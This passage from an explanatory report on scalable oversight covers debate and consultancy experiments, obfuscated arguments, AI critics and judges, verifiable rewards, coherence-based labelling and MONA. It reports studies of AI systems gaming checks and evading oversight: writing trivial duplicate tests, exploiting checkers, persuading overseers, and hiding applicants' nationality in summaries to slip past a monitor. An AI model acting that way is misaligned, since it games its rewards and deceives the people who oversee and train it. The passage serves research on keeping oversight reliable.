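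*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) studied language models that argued without an opponent. The models were equally persuasive for true and false claims when people had little confidence in their own answer. False claims were less persuasive than true ones only when people were already confident of the truth. Truth also had a smaller advantage when a model was arguing than when a person was, and the paper suggests that this advantage may shrink further as models become more persuasive. Debate is supposed to reduce this problem by giving the persuader an opponent.

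### The first experiments with human judges

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for a randomly chosen answer and the judge doesn't know whether it is right. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that it also resembles ordinary use, in which a person decides whether to accept one model's answer.

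Michael and colleagues used human debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team, to stand in for future AI systems. The questions were about science fiction stories from QuALITY, a collection that Wen and colleagues also used. The debaters could read the story, but the judges saw only the arguments and short quotations that software had confirmed as genuine. Judges could stop whenever they liked and lost a few points for each extra round.

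Judges chose the right answer in 84 per cent of debates and 74 per cent of consultancies. Dishonest consultants fooled them 40 per cent of the time. If half the consultants were dishonest, judges must have believed about 88 per cent of the honest ones, so they were 2.2 times as likely to believe an honest consultant as a dishonest one. In the debates, the right answer was about five times as likely to win as the wrong one.

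The judges' mistakes also suggest that debate should cope better than consultancy with skilled arguers. In 52 per cent of the failed consultancies, the judge never got the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, and a more skilled consultant would hide it better. In 46 per cent of the failed debates, the honest debater overlooked helpful evidence, a mistake that more skill would make less common. Judges ended a further quarter of the failed debates after one round, before either side could answer the other. A developer can prevent that by requiring a second round, and one more whenever the judge changes sides.

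When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate made no detectable difference to judges' accuracy (78 per cent, against 80 for consultancy). Judges hardly needed an opponent to expose GPT-4's lies, because they were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer than when it argued for the right one. It is no longer safe to assume that leading models lie this badly.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) did find a benefit with AI debaters. Judges again couldn't read the story and saw only verified quotations from it. People who saw just the question and two possible answers were right 60 per cent of the time. Accuracy was 78 per cent with a single AI consultant and 88 per cent with a debate between two AIs. Letting judges ask questions during the debate didn't help.

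The title's claim about more persuasive models rests on comparisons in which the judges were language models. To make debaters more persuasive without training them, Khan and colleagues had them write several versions of an argument and kept the one that another model predicted the judge would prefer. In debate, this selection helped the correct side more than the wrong side, and judges became more accurate. In consultancy, it helped wrong answers more, and accuracy fell. Human judges saw only highly persuasive debaters, so the study doesn't show that people become more accurate as debaters become more persuasive.

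Khan and colleagues also limit their conclusion to debates with verified evidence. Without such evidence, a dishonest debater could invent a different plot, and a judge who couldn't read the story would have no way to check. Their models were trained with RLHF, which may have made them better at arguing for the truth than for a falsehood. The researchers say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models.

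### Debaters with no hidden text

In both experiments, the honest debater could win by quoting the right sentence from a story the judge hadn't read. A future model's advantage over its judge may instead be better reasoning, which is harder to demonstrate with a quotation. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks, with weaker language models as judges. Debate still beat consultancy. But according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper that reviews the results, debate did not significantly beat asking the judge the question directly when the debaters had no extra information.

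Consultancy is also easy to beat, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, because the consultant is wrong half the time. The models people use are usually better than that. The figures from Michael and colleagues show how much this matters. If a consultant is right with probability q, and judges believe 88 per cent of honest consultants and reject 60 per cent of dishonest ones, then

$$\text{accuracy} = 0.88\,q + 0.60\,(1-q)$$

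Judges are as accurate with consultancy as with debate, at 84 per cent, when the consultant is right about 86 per cent of the time. If the consultant is right 95 per cent of the time, judges' accuracy with consultancy rises to 87 per cent. But they would still accept 40 per cent of the consultant's wrong answers, while wrong answers win only 16 per cent of debates. A developer who compares overall accuracy could therefore abandon debate just when the consultant's errors have become rare and judges have stopped expecting them.

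Kenton and colleagues found some support for this in a version where the AI chose which answer to defend. Training on the judge's verdicts would have been less likely to reinforce wrong answers under debate than under consultancy.

Recchia and colleagues saw a similar pattern in people. Their 192 participants answered questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language, after questioning an AI system that was right three times out of four. Half of the participants first read AI-written arguments for both answers, which amounts to a debate of one round. That half was right 73 per cent of the time and the other half 69 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither group beat the 75 per cent they would have scored by always accepting the AI's answer.

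However, people who had read both arguments did better on questions where the AI was wrong. The researchers hadn't planned that comparison, and the models are now old. People who had read both arguments also gave less accurate final probabilities overall.

### Judges who already hold a view

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) studied judges who already had opinions about the subject, unlike judges of an obscure science fiction story. Thirty-four people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics judged factual claims about the disease, such as whether home-made cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. GPT-4o argued from reference sources for three rounds, either against another copy of itself or as a lone consultant. Each method produced 448 verdicts.

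| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63% | 70% |
| Consultant argues for the right verdict | 62% | 84% |
| Consultant argues for the wrong verdict | 61% | 37% |

The two consultancy rows combine the study's separate counts for judges who initially agreed and initially disagreed with the consultant. Consulting barely changed judges' accuracy, which went from 61 to 60 per cent, because the effects of right and wrong advice cancelled out, as in the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues. Judges sided with 84 per cent of the consultants who were right and 63 per cent of those who were wrong, a likelihood ratio of only 1.3. In debates, the right verdict was 2.3 times as likely to win as the wrong one.

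Debate mainly helped judges who were already right to keep their answers. Judges with mainstream beliefs abandoned a correct answer in 9 per cent of debates, compared with 23 per cent of consultancies. Sceptics improved under both methods, and debate's 4.7-point lead among them wasn't statistically significant.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, to argue both sides. The debaters had no hidden text to reveal. The topics were little-known developments in science and technology, and about half of the judges began with a false belief about their topic. Each person read a single debate, with three turns of up to 100 words per side.

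Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent with debate. With a consultant it went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, although judges became more confident. The rise with debate is statistically significant, but those judges started below 50 per cent, so anything that made them answer at random would also have improved their accuracy. The percentages imply about 92 judges, which gives the final figure for debate a margin of error of 10 points. Judges may therefore have done no better than chance after debate, and the 9-point lead over consultancy could also be due to chance.

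Combining judges' verdicts worked better. When groups of judges voted after reading a debate, and confident votes counted for more, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Discussing the debate before voting did not improve their accuracy further.

Judges' confidence also helped predict whether they were right, but less so than in the earlier work. Judges who were at least 85 per cent confident after a debate were right 75 per cent of the time, and only about a quarter of verdicts reached that level. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, judges were at least 75 per cent confident on 65 per cent of the questions, and they were right on 94 per cent of those. A developer can let judges abstain when they are unsure, but even confident judges would often be wrong on questions like those Carro and colleagues used.

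The debaters in that experiment defended claims the researchers had assigned to them. In training, a dishonest debater might be free to choose the falsehood that is easiest to defend, so the results describe the average case rather than the worst, as Carro and colleagues acknowledge. They also cite theoretical work showing that a dishonest debater could win by exploiting the judge's systematic errors.

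None of these studies trained the debaters on human verdicts. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained debaters, but with an AI judge and on mathematics problems with known answers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI developer using debate or a similar method in production.

### A flaw that neither side can find

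The honest debater can expose a false argument only if it can find the flaw. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano found from debates between people that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They had no fix for this "obfuscated arguments" problem. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) defines an obfuscated argument as one that both debaters know is flawed, although finding the flaw would take either of them an impossible amount of computation.

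For example, suppose the dishonest debater claims that a number hundreds of digits long is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A quick calculation shows that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. The dishonest debater divides the possible values of the smaller factor into a thousand ranges and states, for each range, that no factor lies there. One of these statements is false, but the honest debater can't tell which without factoring the number, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time. A guess has a one in a thousand chance of being right. The judge sees a thousand plausible statements and an opponent who can't point to a mistake in any of them.

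The judge in this example could trust the quick calculation instead. A judge has no such shortcut for an argument that relies on a thousand small observations of a new model's behaviour to show that it is safe. Rejecting all long arguments would not help much either, since some true conclusions need them.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) replied in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each smaller claim is true, so it doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then chooses an estimate to dispute, and the debate continues on that smaller claim.

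In the factoring example, the estimator can give every statement a 99.9 per cent chance of being true. If the judge treats the statements as independent, the chance that all thousand are true is

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

so the estimator can assign high probabilities to every part and still doubt the whole. The prover could show that these estimates are poor only by telling the false statement from the true ones, and it can't do that either.

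The same estimates would also prevent an honest prover from convincing the estimator. If all thousand statements were true, the prover could show that each estimate was too low by only a tenth of a percentage point, and the estimator could still doubt the conclusion. The guarantee therefore depends on a stability assumption. Roughly, a true claim must have at least one argument whose conclusion still holds when the probabilities of its parts are slightly wrong. Three separate tests that are each sufficient to establish the conclusion would meet this condition, but a chain of a thousand steps that all have to be right would not.

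The protocol also assumes that the debaters have comparable computing power and that training brings them close to their best strategies. In the safety case sketch, training is expected to reach those strategies only approximately. Most importantly for human feedback, a person still answers the small questions at the end, and the theory takes those answers as given. The protocol therefore helps with long arguments but does not protect the judge from a debater who can mislead them about a short one.

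### AI-written critiques

In the kind of AI assistance Leike described, a second model criticises the output for the rater, and no model replies to the criticism. This takes fewer resources than a full debate, but the rater hears only one side, much as in consultancy, and that side usually argues that something is wrong.

The critic may invent problems. Suppose 100 of 1,000 programs are faulty. The critic reports faults in 90 of them and in 270 of the 900 sound programs, so three-quarters of its reports are false. If raters accept all the real reports and dismiss 90% of the false ones, they reject 90 faulty programs and 27 sound ones. If the critic becomes persuasive enough that raters dismiss only half the false reports, they reject 135 sound programs, which is more than the total number of faulty ones.

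For a release decision, wrongly rejecting sound work is usually the safer mistake. In training, though, it can do harm by teaching the model to avoid correct code that attracts plausible complaints. The developer makes this more likely by rewarding the critic whenever a rater accepts its complaint. Rewarding only true complaints would avoid the problem, but requires ground truth. The developer can also let the first model answer the critique, as Khan and colleagues suggest for critiques that are hard to evaluate. This turns the exchange back into a short debate.

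Critics, like debaters, need to know something the judge doesn't. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which used AI judges, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested critics on proposed answers. As Carro and colleagues summarise the result, the arguments helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is a serious limitation if superhuman persuasion arrives before other superhuman abilities. A model that argues persuasively but can't tell whether a program works will write a persuasive critique either way, and adding a second such model gives the judge more arguments but no more evidence.

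### What to measure before relying on debate

A team that plans to rely on debate should measure how often its judges are right when the stronger debater argues for the wrong answer. The experiments with human judges and AI debaters pitted copies of the same model against each other, but identical copies may not argue equally well. A model may defend its own mistakes more fluently than it attacks them. It could also deliberately argue the honest side badly to get a wrong answer accepted.

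Khan and colleagues measured debaters' skill with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where a player rated 200 points higher wins about 76 per cent of the time. If α is the judge's accuracy with equal debaters, and the dishonest debater is D points stronger, the rating formula implies

$$\text{odds of a right verdict} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\times 10^{-D/400}$$

Applied to the four debate experiments with human judges, it gives these projections:

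| Experiment | What the debaters could draw on | Accuracy measured in the debates | Projected accuracy if the wrong side were 200 points stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Hidden story, verified quotations | 88% | 70% |
| Michael and colleagues | Hidden story, verified quotations | 84% | 62% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Reference sources | 70% | 43% |
| Carro and colleagues | No hidden text | 58% | 30% |

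The decline down the table suggests that debate can tolerate only a small skill gap between debaters when judges can't check the evidence. It doesn't show that debate has become less reliable over time, because the rows differ in their judges, topics and models. None of the experiments tested the values in the last column, and the formula assumes that a skill advantage has the same effect on every question.

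To measure this directly, a team needs questions from its own field with known answers that its judges can't easily work out. It can have the best available model argue for the wrong side, keeping the most persuasive of 16 versions of each argument, and have a weaker model argue for the right side. It should also let the wrong side choose which false answer to defend. The team should keep results from tests where the right side has the advantage separate from those where the wrong side does, because averaging them would hide the problem, as it did for consultants in the COVID-19 study.

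The team can compare these results with how well judges do alone and how well they would do by always accepting the model's answer. For training, it also needs to know how far the method favours telling the truth over deception, which *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) measures with the agent score difference. If the difference is negative on some kind of task, training on those debates would teach the model to deceive its judges, even if the judges were right more often than they would be alone.

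## Replacing human approval with other training signals

A debate still ends with a person's verdict, so a debater who misleads the judge can earn reward for it. A developer can instead train the model on results that a program can check, an AI judge's verdicts, or agreement among the model's own answers. For agents, a developer can also keep the overseer's approval but change what it rewards. People keep some role in all of these methods, and a model that can mislead them in that role may still benefit from doing so.

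### Rewards from checkable results

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer and returns the reward. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) attributes the recent progress of reasoning models to this method. For the booking program, the checker could generate random pairs of bookings, mark every minute that either one covers, and compare the result with the program's output. The checker doesn't use the model's explanation, so a more convincing explanation doesn't raise the reward.

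Random tests can also catch faults that people overlook. If a program fails on a share φ of possible inputs, its chance of passing k random tests is

$$(1-\varphi)^k$$

When start and end times are random, one booking falls inside the other in a third of pairs, so the faulty program has only a 1.7 per cent chance of passing ten tests. A fault that appears in one pair in a thousand would go undetected in ten tests 99 per cent of the time. The checker would need about 3,000 tests to have a 95 per cent chance of catching it, which is still practical for a small program.

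A formal proof covers every possible input instead of a sample. The program Lean checks each step of a proof written in a formal language. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) mentions a training method that rewards models for counterexamples Lean has verified. However, a proof establishes only the statement someone chose to prove. If a developer asks for proof that the merged calendar never contains overlapping blocks, a program that always returns an empty calendar would satisfy that statement.

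Most tasks have no such checker, and even where one exists, a model may learn to exploit it. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) had a language model write ten tests for a coding problem and then write code to pass them. They told the model to be a bad programmer, which left room for training to improve it. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much they covered. When the problem was to sort a list of numbers, the trained model wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and its program returned the list unchanged. All ten tests were correct and the program passed them. Because the reward included a small penalty for long code, this program earned slightly more than one that sorted the list.

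An agent has more reason to exploit the checks on an impossible task, because no honest attempt can pass. *Honesty Is a Race* cites research in which coding agents often exploited the tests for such tasks. Checkers that include a language model can also be fooled. Researchers training an agent on the checker from *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, found that the agent had learned to produce output that the checker's language model wrongly accepted. They stopped this by adding another check.

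*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* tested training against flawed checkers on a task where software could calculate the true reward for every output. The checkers' scores rose while the true reward fell. The experiment used models with only 4 billion parameters, one kind of task and one training recipe. An exact check of the final outcome had a different weakness, because its rewards levelled off within a few steps and left the models little more to learn from.

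People are still needed to find out whether a model is exploiting its checker. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) notes that detecting exploits afterwards takes human experts or AI judges, and either may fail. It instead plants known weaknesses in the test environment, so that software can detect when an agent uses one. This measures how readily a model cheats, but it can't reveal weaknesses that nobody planted. A reviewer searching for those will read the agent's code and comments, and a persuasive model may have a harmless explanation for every odd line. Still, the reviewer is better placed than an ordinary rater, because a single failing input proves the program wrong, however persuasive the comments are.

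### AI feedback against written principles

On tasks that no program can check, a developer can have a language model judge the answers. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a set of principles, such as being honest about uncertainty. A judge model reads a prompt, two answers and a principle, and picks the answer that follows the principle better. A reward model then learns from these choices instead of human raters' comparisons, and the rest of the training works as in RLHF. Developers can also give the judge a rubric listing the points a good answer should cover, and reward the model being trained for each point the judge finds.

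An AI judge doesn't get tired, and a developer can audit it on thousands of answers with known verdicts for much less than it would cost to audit human raters. But the judge learned what a good answer looks like largely from people, and it can exaggerate their habits in judging answers.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied how four reward models and three general-purpose language models, acting as judges, responded to five features of answers: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they took answers to 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite them to exaggerate it while changing as little else as possible. Three people then compared each original with its rewrite. The models' preferences conflicted with the human majority in 39.4 per cent of evaluations, compared with 50 per cent expected from random choice.

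The models would probably do better on ordinary answers, because the researchers built these pairs around features likely to mislead a judge. The figure also measures disagreement with people, who can be wrong themselves. But people slightly disliked the exaggerated features (an average correlation of −0.12 with their choices), while a strong reward model favoured them (a correlation of 0.36). The general-purpose judges preferred the sycophantic answer about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for people. Replacing raters with these judges could therefore increase the reward for flattery.

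Some of these preferences may come from the human comparisons that reward models learn from. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one answer had list formatting, people picked it 65.5 per cent of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained the reward models with extra examples in which the worse answer had the unwanted feature. The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent overall, but on sycophancy it rose from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent because the correction went too far.

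Persuasive wording affects AI judges too. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) tested 14 judge models on solutions to mathematical problems, and even the most robust gave scores up to 4.2 per cent higher when the wording was persuasive. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), which tested judges that read both images and text, ordinary plausible explanations not meant to persuade shifted verdicts about as much, on average, as deliberate persuasion.

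The damage depends on the quality of the judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on medical and science questions with two judges. The weaker judge agreed with a reference panel 76 to 82 per cent of the time. Training against it raised the reward sharply, but the panel's score rose much less and then levelled off. The stronger judge agreed with the panel 92 per cent of the time, and its reward and the panel's score rose together. The panel still considered 15 to 28 per cent of the credit newly gained from the stronger judge undeserved, although this share did not grow during training.

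People still have to write the principles and check whether the AI judge applies them as intended. Comparing the judge's verdicts with known answers is safer than relying on its stated reasons, which are also written by a model and could mislead people. If there are no known answers, the developer has to trust the judge.

### Agreement among a model's own answers

A language model learns a good deal about what is true from its training text, so a developer might try to use that knowledge without relying on human judgments. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) do this in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* with an algorithm called internal coherence maximization (ICM). Jiaxin Wen also led the 2024 study in which training made models better at misleading raters.

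ICM takes a collection of unlabelled claims, such as "this solution is correct", and looks for a set of true and false labels that fit together. It gives each set D a score:

$$U(D) = \alpha\,P(D) - I(D)$$

To calculate P, the algorithm shows the model all the labels except one and takes the log of the probability that the model gives to the missing label. It repeats this for every label and adds up the results. The term I is the number of contradictions, such as answer A being labeled better than answer B and B also being labeled better than A. The constant α sets the weight of predictability relative to consistency.

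There are far too many possible sets to try them all, so the algorithm searches step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
2. It picks another claim and chooses the label that the model finds most likely, given the others.
3. If two labels contradict each other, it switches to the consistent combination with the highest score.
4. It keeps the change if the total score rises. If the score falls, it keeps the change only occasionally, and less often as the search goes on.
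5. It repeats this, sometimes returning to earlier claims, and the developer trains the model on the finished labels.

The results are impressive:

| Task | Accuracy after training on ICM's labels | Accuracy after training on other labels |
|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to maths problems | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Recognising common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Picking the more helpful and harmless answer | 68.0% | 65.5% (human labels) |
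| Guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) |

People who tried the blog task were right only about 60 per cent of the time, so ICM brought out an ability in the model that they lacked. The result for helpful answers is weaker evidence that ICM beats human feedback than it seems, because the test treated the majority vote of four people as correct and so couldn't detect mistakes that most of them shared.

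Wen and colleagues also labelled 5,000 comparisons with a version of ICM, trained a reward model on them, and used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on maths and coding. The scores came from the reward model for Claude 4 Opus, so this comparison also relied on a learned judge.

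Consistent labels can still be consistently wrong. If every label in a set of comparisons is reversed, the set contains no more contradictions than before. ICM chooses the right version only if the model finds it more predictable, and truth may not be the most predictable pattern. For example, labels for 100 booking programs could record which programs work or which ones a rater would approve. Suppose the model gives each label a probability of 85 per cent on the first reading and 90 per cent on the second. With α at 50, the value Wen and colleagues start from, the second set scores higher by

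$$50 \times 100 \times (\ln 0.90 - \ln 0.85) \approx 286$$

ICM would then favour the labels that record what convinces people. The probabilities are invented, but in such a case a longer search would only find the wrong labels more reliably.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) found in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that methods without labels do pick up the wrong pattern. They tested several, including a stand-in for ICM that takes less compute. When statements differed in both accuracy and political leaning, most methods sorted them by politics even when prompted for accuracy. On maths problems, performance dropped when the prompt described a character who agreed with one of the solutions. They also tried training sets where nearly every example had the same label, as in a search for rare malicious code, and questions with no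 definite answer. No method did reliably well on any of these challenges.

ICM also can't discover a standard that the model doesn't already have. When Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than guessing.

People therefore have to choose the question and check that the model has understood it. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), a theoretical account of such methods, similarly calls the full training process semi-supervised, because the search for coherence, which uses no labels, is only one part of it.

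People can also supply a few labels themselves. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) used ICM to infer how different personas would answer survey questions. The researchers then got human labels for the four answers with the lowest ICM confidence, fixed those labels and reran the algorithm. Accuracy improved substantially for the three weakest personas, with a gain of 33 per cent for one representing Nigeria. This uses people's time well, but people never check wrong answers that have high ICM confidence. A mistaken human label could also do more harm here than in ordinary training, because the algorithm adjusts the other labels to agree with it. A developer could reduce the first problem by also having people check a random sample of labels.

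### Approving steps without waiting for results

An agent that works over many steps can build up to a deception. Suppose it writes a report that persuades its overseer that nobody in the office makes nested bookings, then submits the faulty program a week later. The overseer approves the program, but would have rejected it without the report. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the report some of the credit for the approval, so the agent learns to influence its overseer in advance. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind call this multi-step reward hacking.

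Their remedy is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), which rewards each step for how useful the overseer expects it to be instead of for its later results. For the action at step i, ordinary training and MONA maximise

$$\text{ordinary: } r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \cdots \qquad \text{MONA: } r^I_i + r^A_i$$

where r is the reward at each step, γ reduces the weight of later rewards, r<sup>I</sup> is the immediate reward and r<sup>A</sup> is the overseer's forward-looking approval. Under MONA, the report on nested bookings would earn only what the overseer thought of it at the time. Approval of the program a week later would add nothing to it.

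One experiment tested this on loan applications. The agent, based on Gemini 1.5 Flash, read an invented application and wrote a summary that was supposed to leave out the applicant's nationality. It then accepted or rejected the loan, seeing only its own summary. The agent gained 1 point for a correct decision and lost 1 point for a wrong one. A monitor deducted up to 1 point if the summary alluded to nationality.

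The researchers had rigged the data. The correct decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70 per cent of the time but matched nationality every time, because the Welsh applicants were always supposed to get the loan and the English ones never were. An agent that ignored nationality could therefore average at most

$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.4$$

while one that used it could average 1.

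With ordinary training, the agent scored well above 0.4, and the monitor deducted almost nothing. The agent had learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more doubtfully when the applicant was English. When the researchers switched only the nationalities, its score fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and switching the nationalities did not change its score.

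The difference comes from how each method credits the summary, shown here for an agent that reads its own signal perfectly and doesn't discount later rewards:

| | Monitor's deduction | Average reward for the decision | Credit to the summary, ordinary training | Credit to the summary, MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral summary | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Summary with a hidden signal | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

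Ordinary training favours the hidden signal by 0.6 points, while MONA gives the agent no reason to prefer it, even though the monitor can't detect the signal. A summary could still contain a signal by accident under MONA.

The approval must not depend on what actually happens next. Farquhar and colleagues also tried scoring each summary by having a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision, and the hidden signals came back, because the agent learned which tone would sway that copy. This is a reason to be cautious about the hindsight ratings that Liang and colleagues proposed, which can reward results that the agent arranged over several steps. Farquhar and colleagues argue that foresight will be safer for future superhuman systems if other methods deal with deception within a step. But if a model becomes superhuman at persuasion before it is good at long-range planning, deception within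 a step is the more urgent problem, and hindsight may be the better choice.

MONA does not stop a model from persuading its overseer within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues show formally that the agent still has an incentive to influence approval at the current step, but not at later steps. Suppose an honest plan is worth 0.4 and the overseer values it correctly. A faulty plan is worth −1, but its explanation is so convincing that the overseer values it at 0.7. MONA then rewards the faulty plan more, and training never corrects the mistake because it ignores the plan's results. Asking the agent to justify its actions can make this worse. Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping each step small enough for an overseer to evaluate accurately, which for a research agent might mean approving one experiment at a time instead of a finished paper.

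MONA can also make a model less capable, because the agent won't learn good plans whose value the overseer can't see. In a 2016 match, the Go program AlphaGo played a brilliant move that top players first thought was a blunder. An overseer forecasting its value would probably have marked it down. A lower training score doesn't always mean worse performance, though. In the coding experiment, the MONA agent earned less measured reward than the agent that repeated one easy test, but its programs did better on independent tests. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, which they considered too weak to need it.

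Performance may suffer more when the approval comes from an imperfect model. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) revisits another of the original experiments, in which an agent can block a camera and score twice. In the published data, the agent cheated in 91.5 per cent of cases with ordinary training. Under MONA with ideal approval, it never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9 per cent of the time. Heath replaced the ideal approval with that of a trained model. The best resulting agent didn't cheat either, but it behaved as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so it may simply have needed more training.

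### Comparing the four signals

A developer can use different signals for different parts of a task. For the booking program, the developer could base the reward for the code on random tests and use an AI judge to check whether the explanation includes the program's known limits.

| Signal | Tasks it covers | Remaining role for people | Known way of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable results | Code, mathematics and other work that a program can verify | Deciding what to check and looking for exploits | The model passes the check without doing the task |
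| AI feedback against written principles | Most tasks whose outputs a judge model can read | Writing the principles and checking how the judge applies them | The judge rewards style, flattery or persuasive wording |
| Agreement among the model's own answers | Questions about concepts the model already understands | Choosing the question, checking its interpretation and supplying some labels | The labels consistently follow something other than the truth |
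| MONA | Multi-step tasks where an overseer can judge each step in advance | Approving steps, or checking the model that approves them | The agent persuades the overseer within one step, or never learns good plans that the overseer can't appreciate |

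## Deciding when human approval no longer counts as evidence

An approval can become too weak to act on long before it stops being evidence at all. In the illustrative audit, approvals had a likelihood ratio of 1.1 even when the explanations were most persuasive, slightly above the ratio of 1 that would make them uninformative. Whether an approval is strong enough depends on how confident the developer was beforehand and how confident it needs to be to act, so the developer must decide separately for each task and model.

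### The decision rule

Suppose a reviewer is 80 per cent sure that an output is safe, and the developer requires 95 per cent. The odds are 4 to 1 and need to be 19 to 1, so the approval must have a likelihood ratio of at least 19/4, or 4.75. If reviewers approve 80 per cent of right outputs, they may approve at most 0.80/4.75 of wrong ones, or about 17 per cent. In general, if p is the confidence before the verdict, t the confidence required and h the share of right outputs that reviewers approve, the highest acceptable false approval rate is

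$$f_{\max} = h \times \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-t}{t}$$

With h at 80 per cent, this gives the following limits:

| Confidence before the verdict | 95% required | 99% required | 99.9% required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.2% | 0.8% | 0.08% |
| 80% | 17% | 3.2% | 0.3% |
| 90% | 38% | 7.3% | 0.7% |

The required confidence depends on how much harm mistakes would do. Accepting an output is worthwhile when the odds that it is right exceed the harm from accepting a wrong output divided by the harm from holding back a right one. Requiring 95 per cent confidence therefore means treating a wrong acceptance as 19 times as harmful as holding back a right output. If a bad release would do about a thousand times as much harm as a needless delay, the developer needs 99.9 per cent confidence. Reviewers who start out 80 per cent confident would then have to reject about 940 wrong outputs in an audit,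 without one mistake, to show that their false approval rate is low enough. A developer is unlikely to have 940 release proposals that it knows to be unsafe, so it can't justify such a release by human approval alone.

The starting figure of 80 per cent should come from evidence such as the model's record on similar tasks with known answers. If the reviewer became 80 per cent sure by reading the model's explanation and then approved the output because of that same explanation, the calculation would count the explanation twice.

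Few of the experiments described earlier reached a ratio of 4.75. The ratio was only 4.3 even when people checked facts against three paragraphs of the source. In the two debate experiments with verified quotations, the right answer won five to seven times as often as the wrong one. That would be enough, but only for reading questions like the ones tested.

### Uncertain measurements and second reviewers

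The developer should compare the limit with the upper end of the measured range. If reviewers approve 37 of the 246 wrong outputs in an audit, the measured rate is 15 per cent, which is below the limit of 17. But the margin of error is 4.5 points, so the true rate could be 19.5 per cent. At that rate, an approval would raise the reviewer's confidence only to 94 per cent. The upper end would fall below the limit only if reviewers approved no more than 31 of the 246.

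OpenAI wrote in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) that, for some dangerous capabilities, it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had, even without direct evidence. It makes sense for a developer to apply the same standard to its own reviewers, and to stop counting their approval as evidence once it cannot rule out that the model can manipulate them into giving it.

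A second reviewer may do little to make up the shortfall if both reviewers read the same explanation. If each reviewer approves 80 per cent of right outputs and 32 per cent of wrong ones, one approval has a ratio of 2.5. Two independent approvals would have a ratio of 6.25 and raise confidence from 80 to 96 per cent. But if both reviewers read the same explanation, the second might approve 90 per cent of the right outputs that the first approved and 75 per cent of the wrong ones. The second approval would then have a ratio of only 1.2, and the two approvals together would raise confidence from 80 to 92 per cent.

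A model's argument can mislead outside reviewers as well as company staff if both read the same model-written summary. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would independently evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Outside assessors are less likely to share the company's incentives, but they still need the original records or tests of their own.

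### How an audit can mislead

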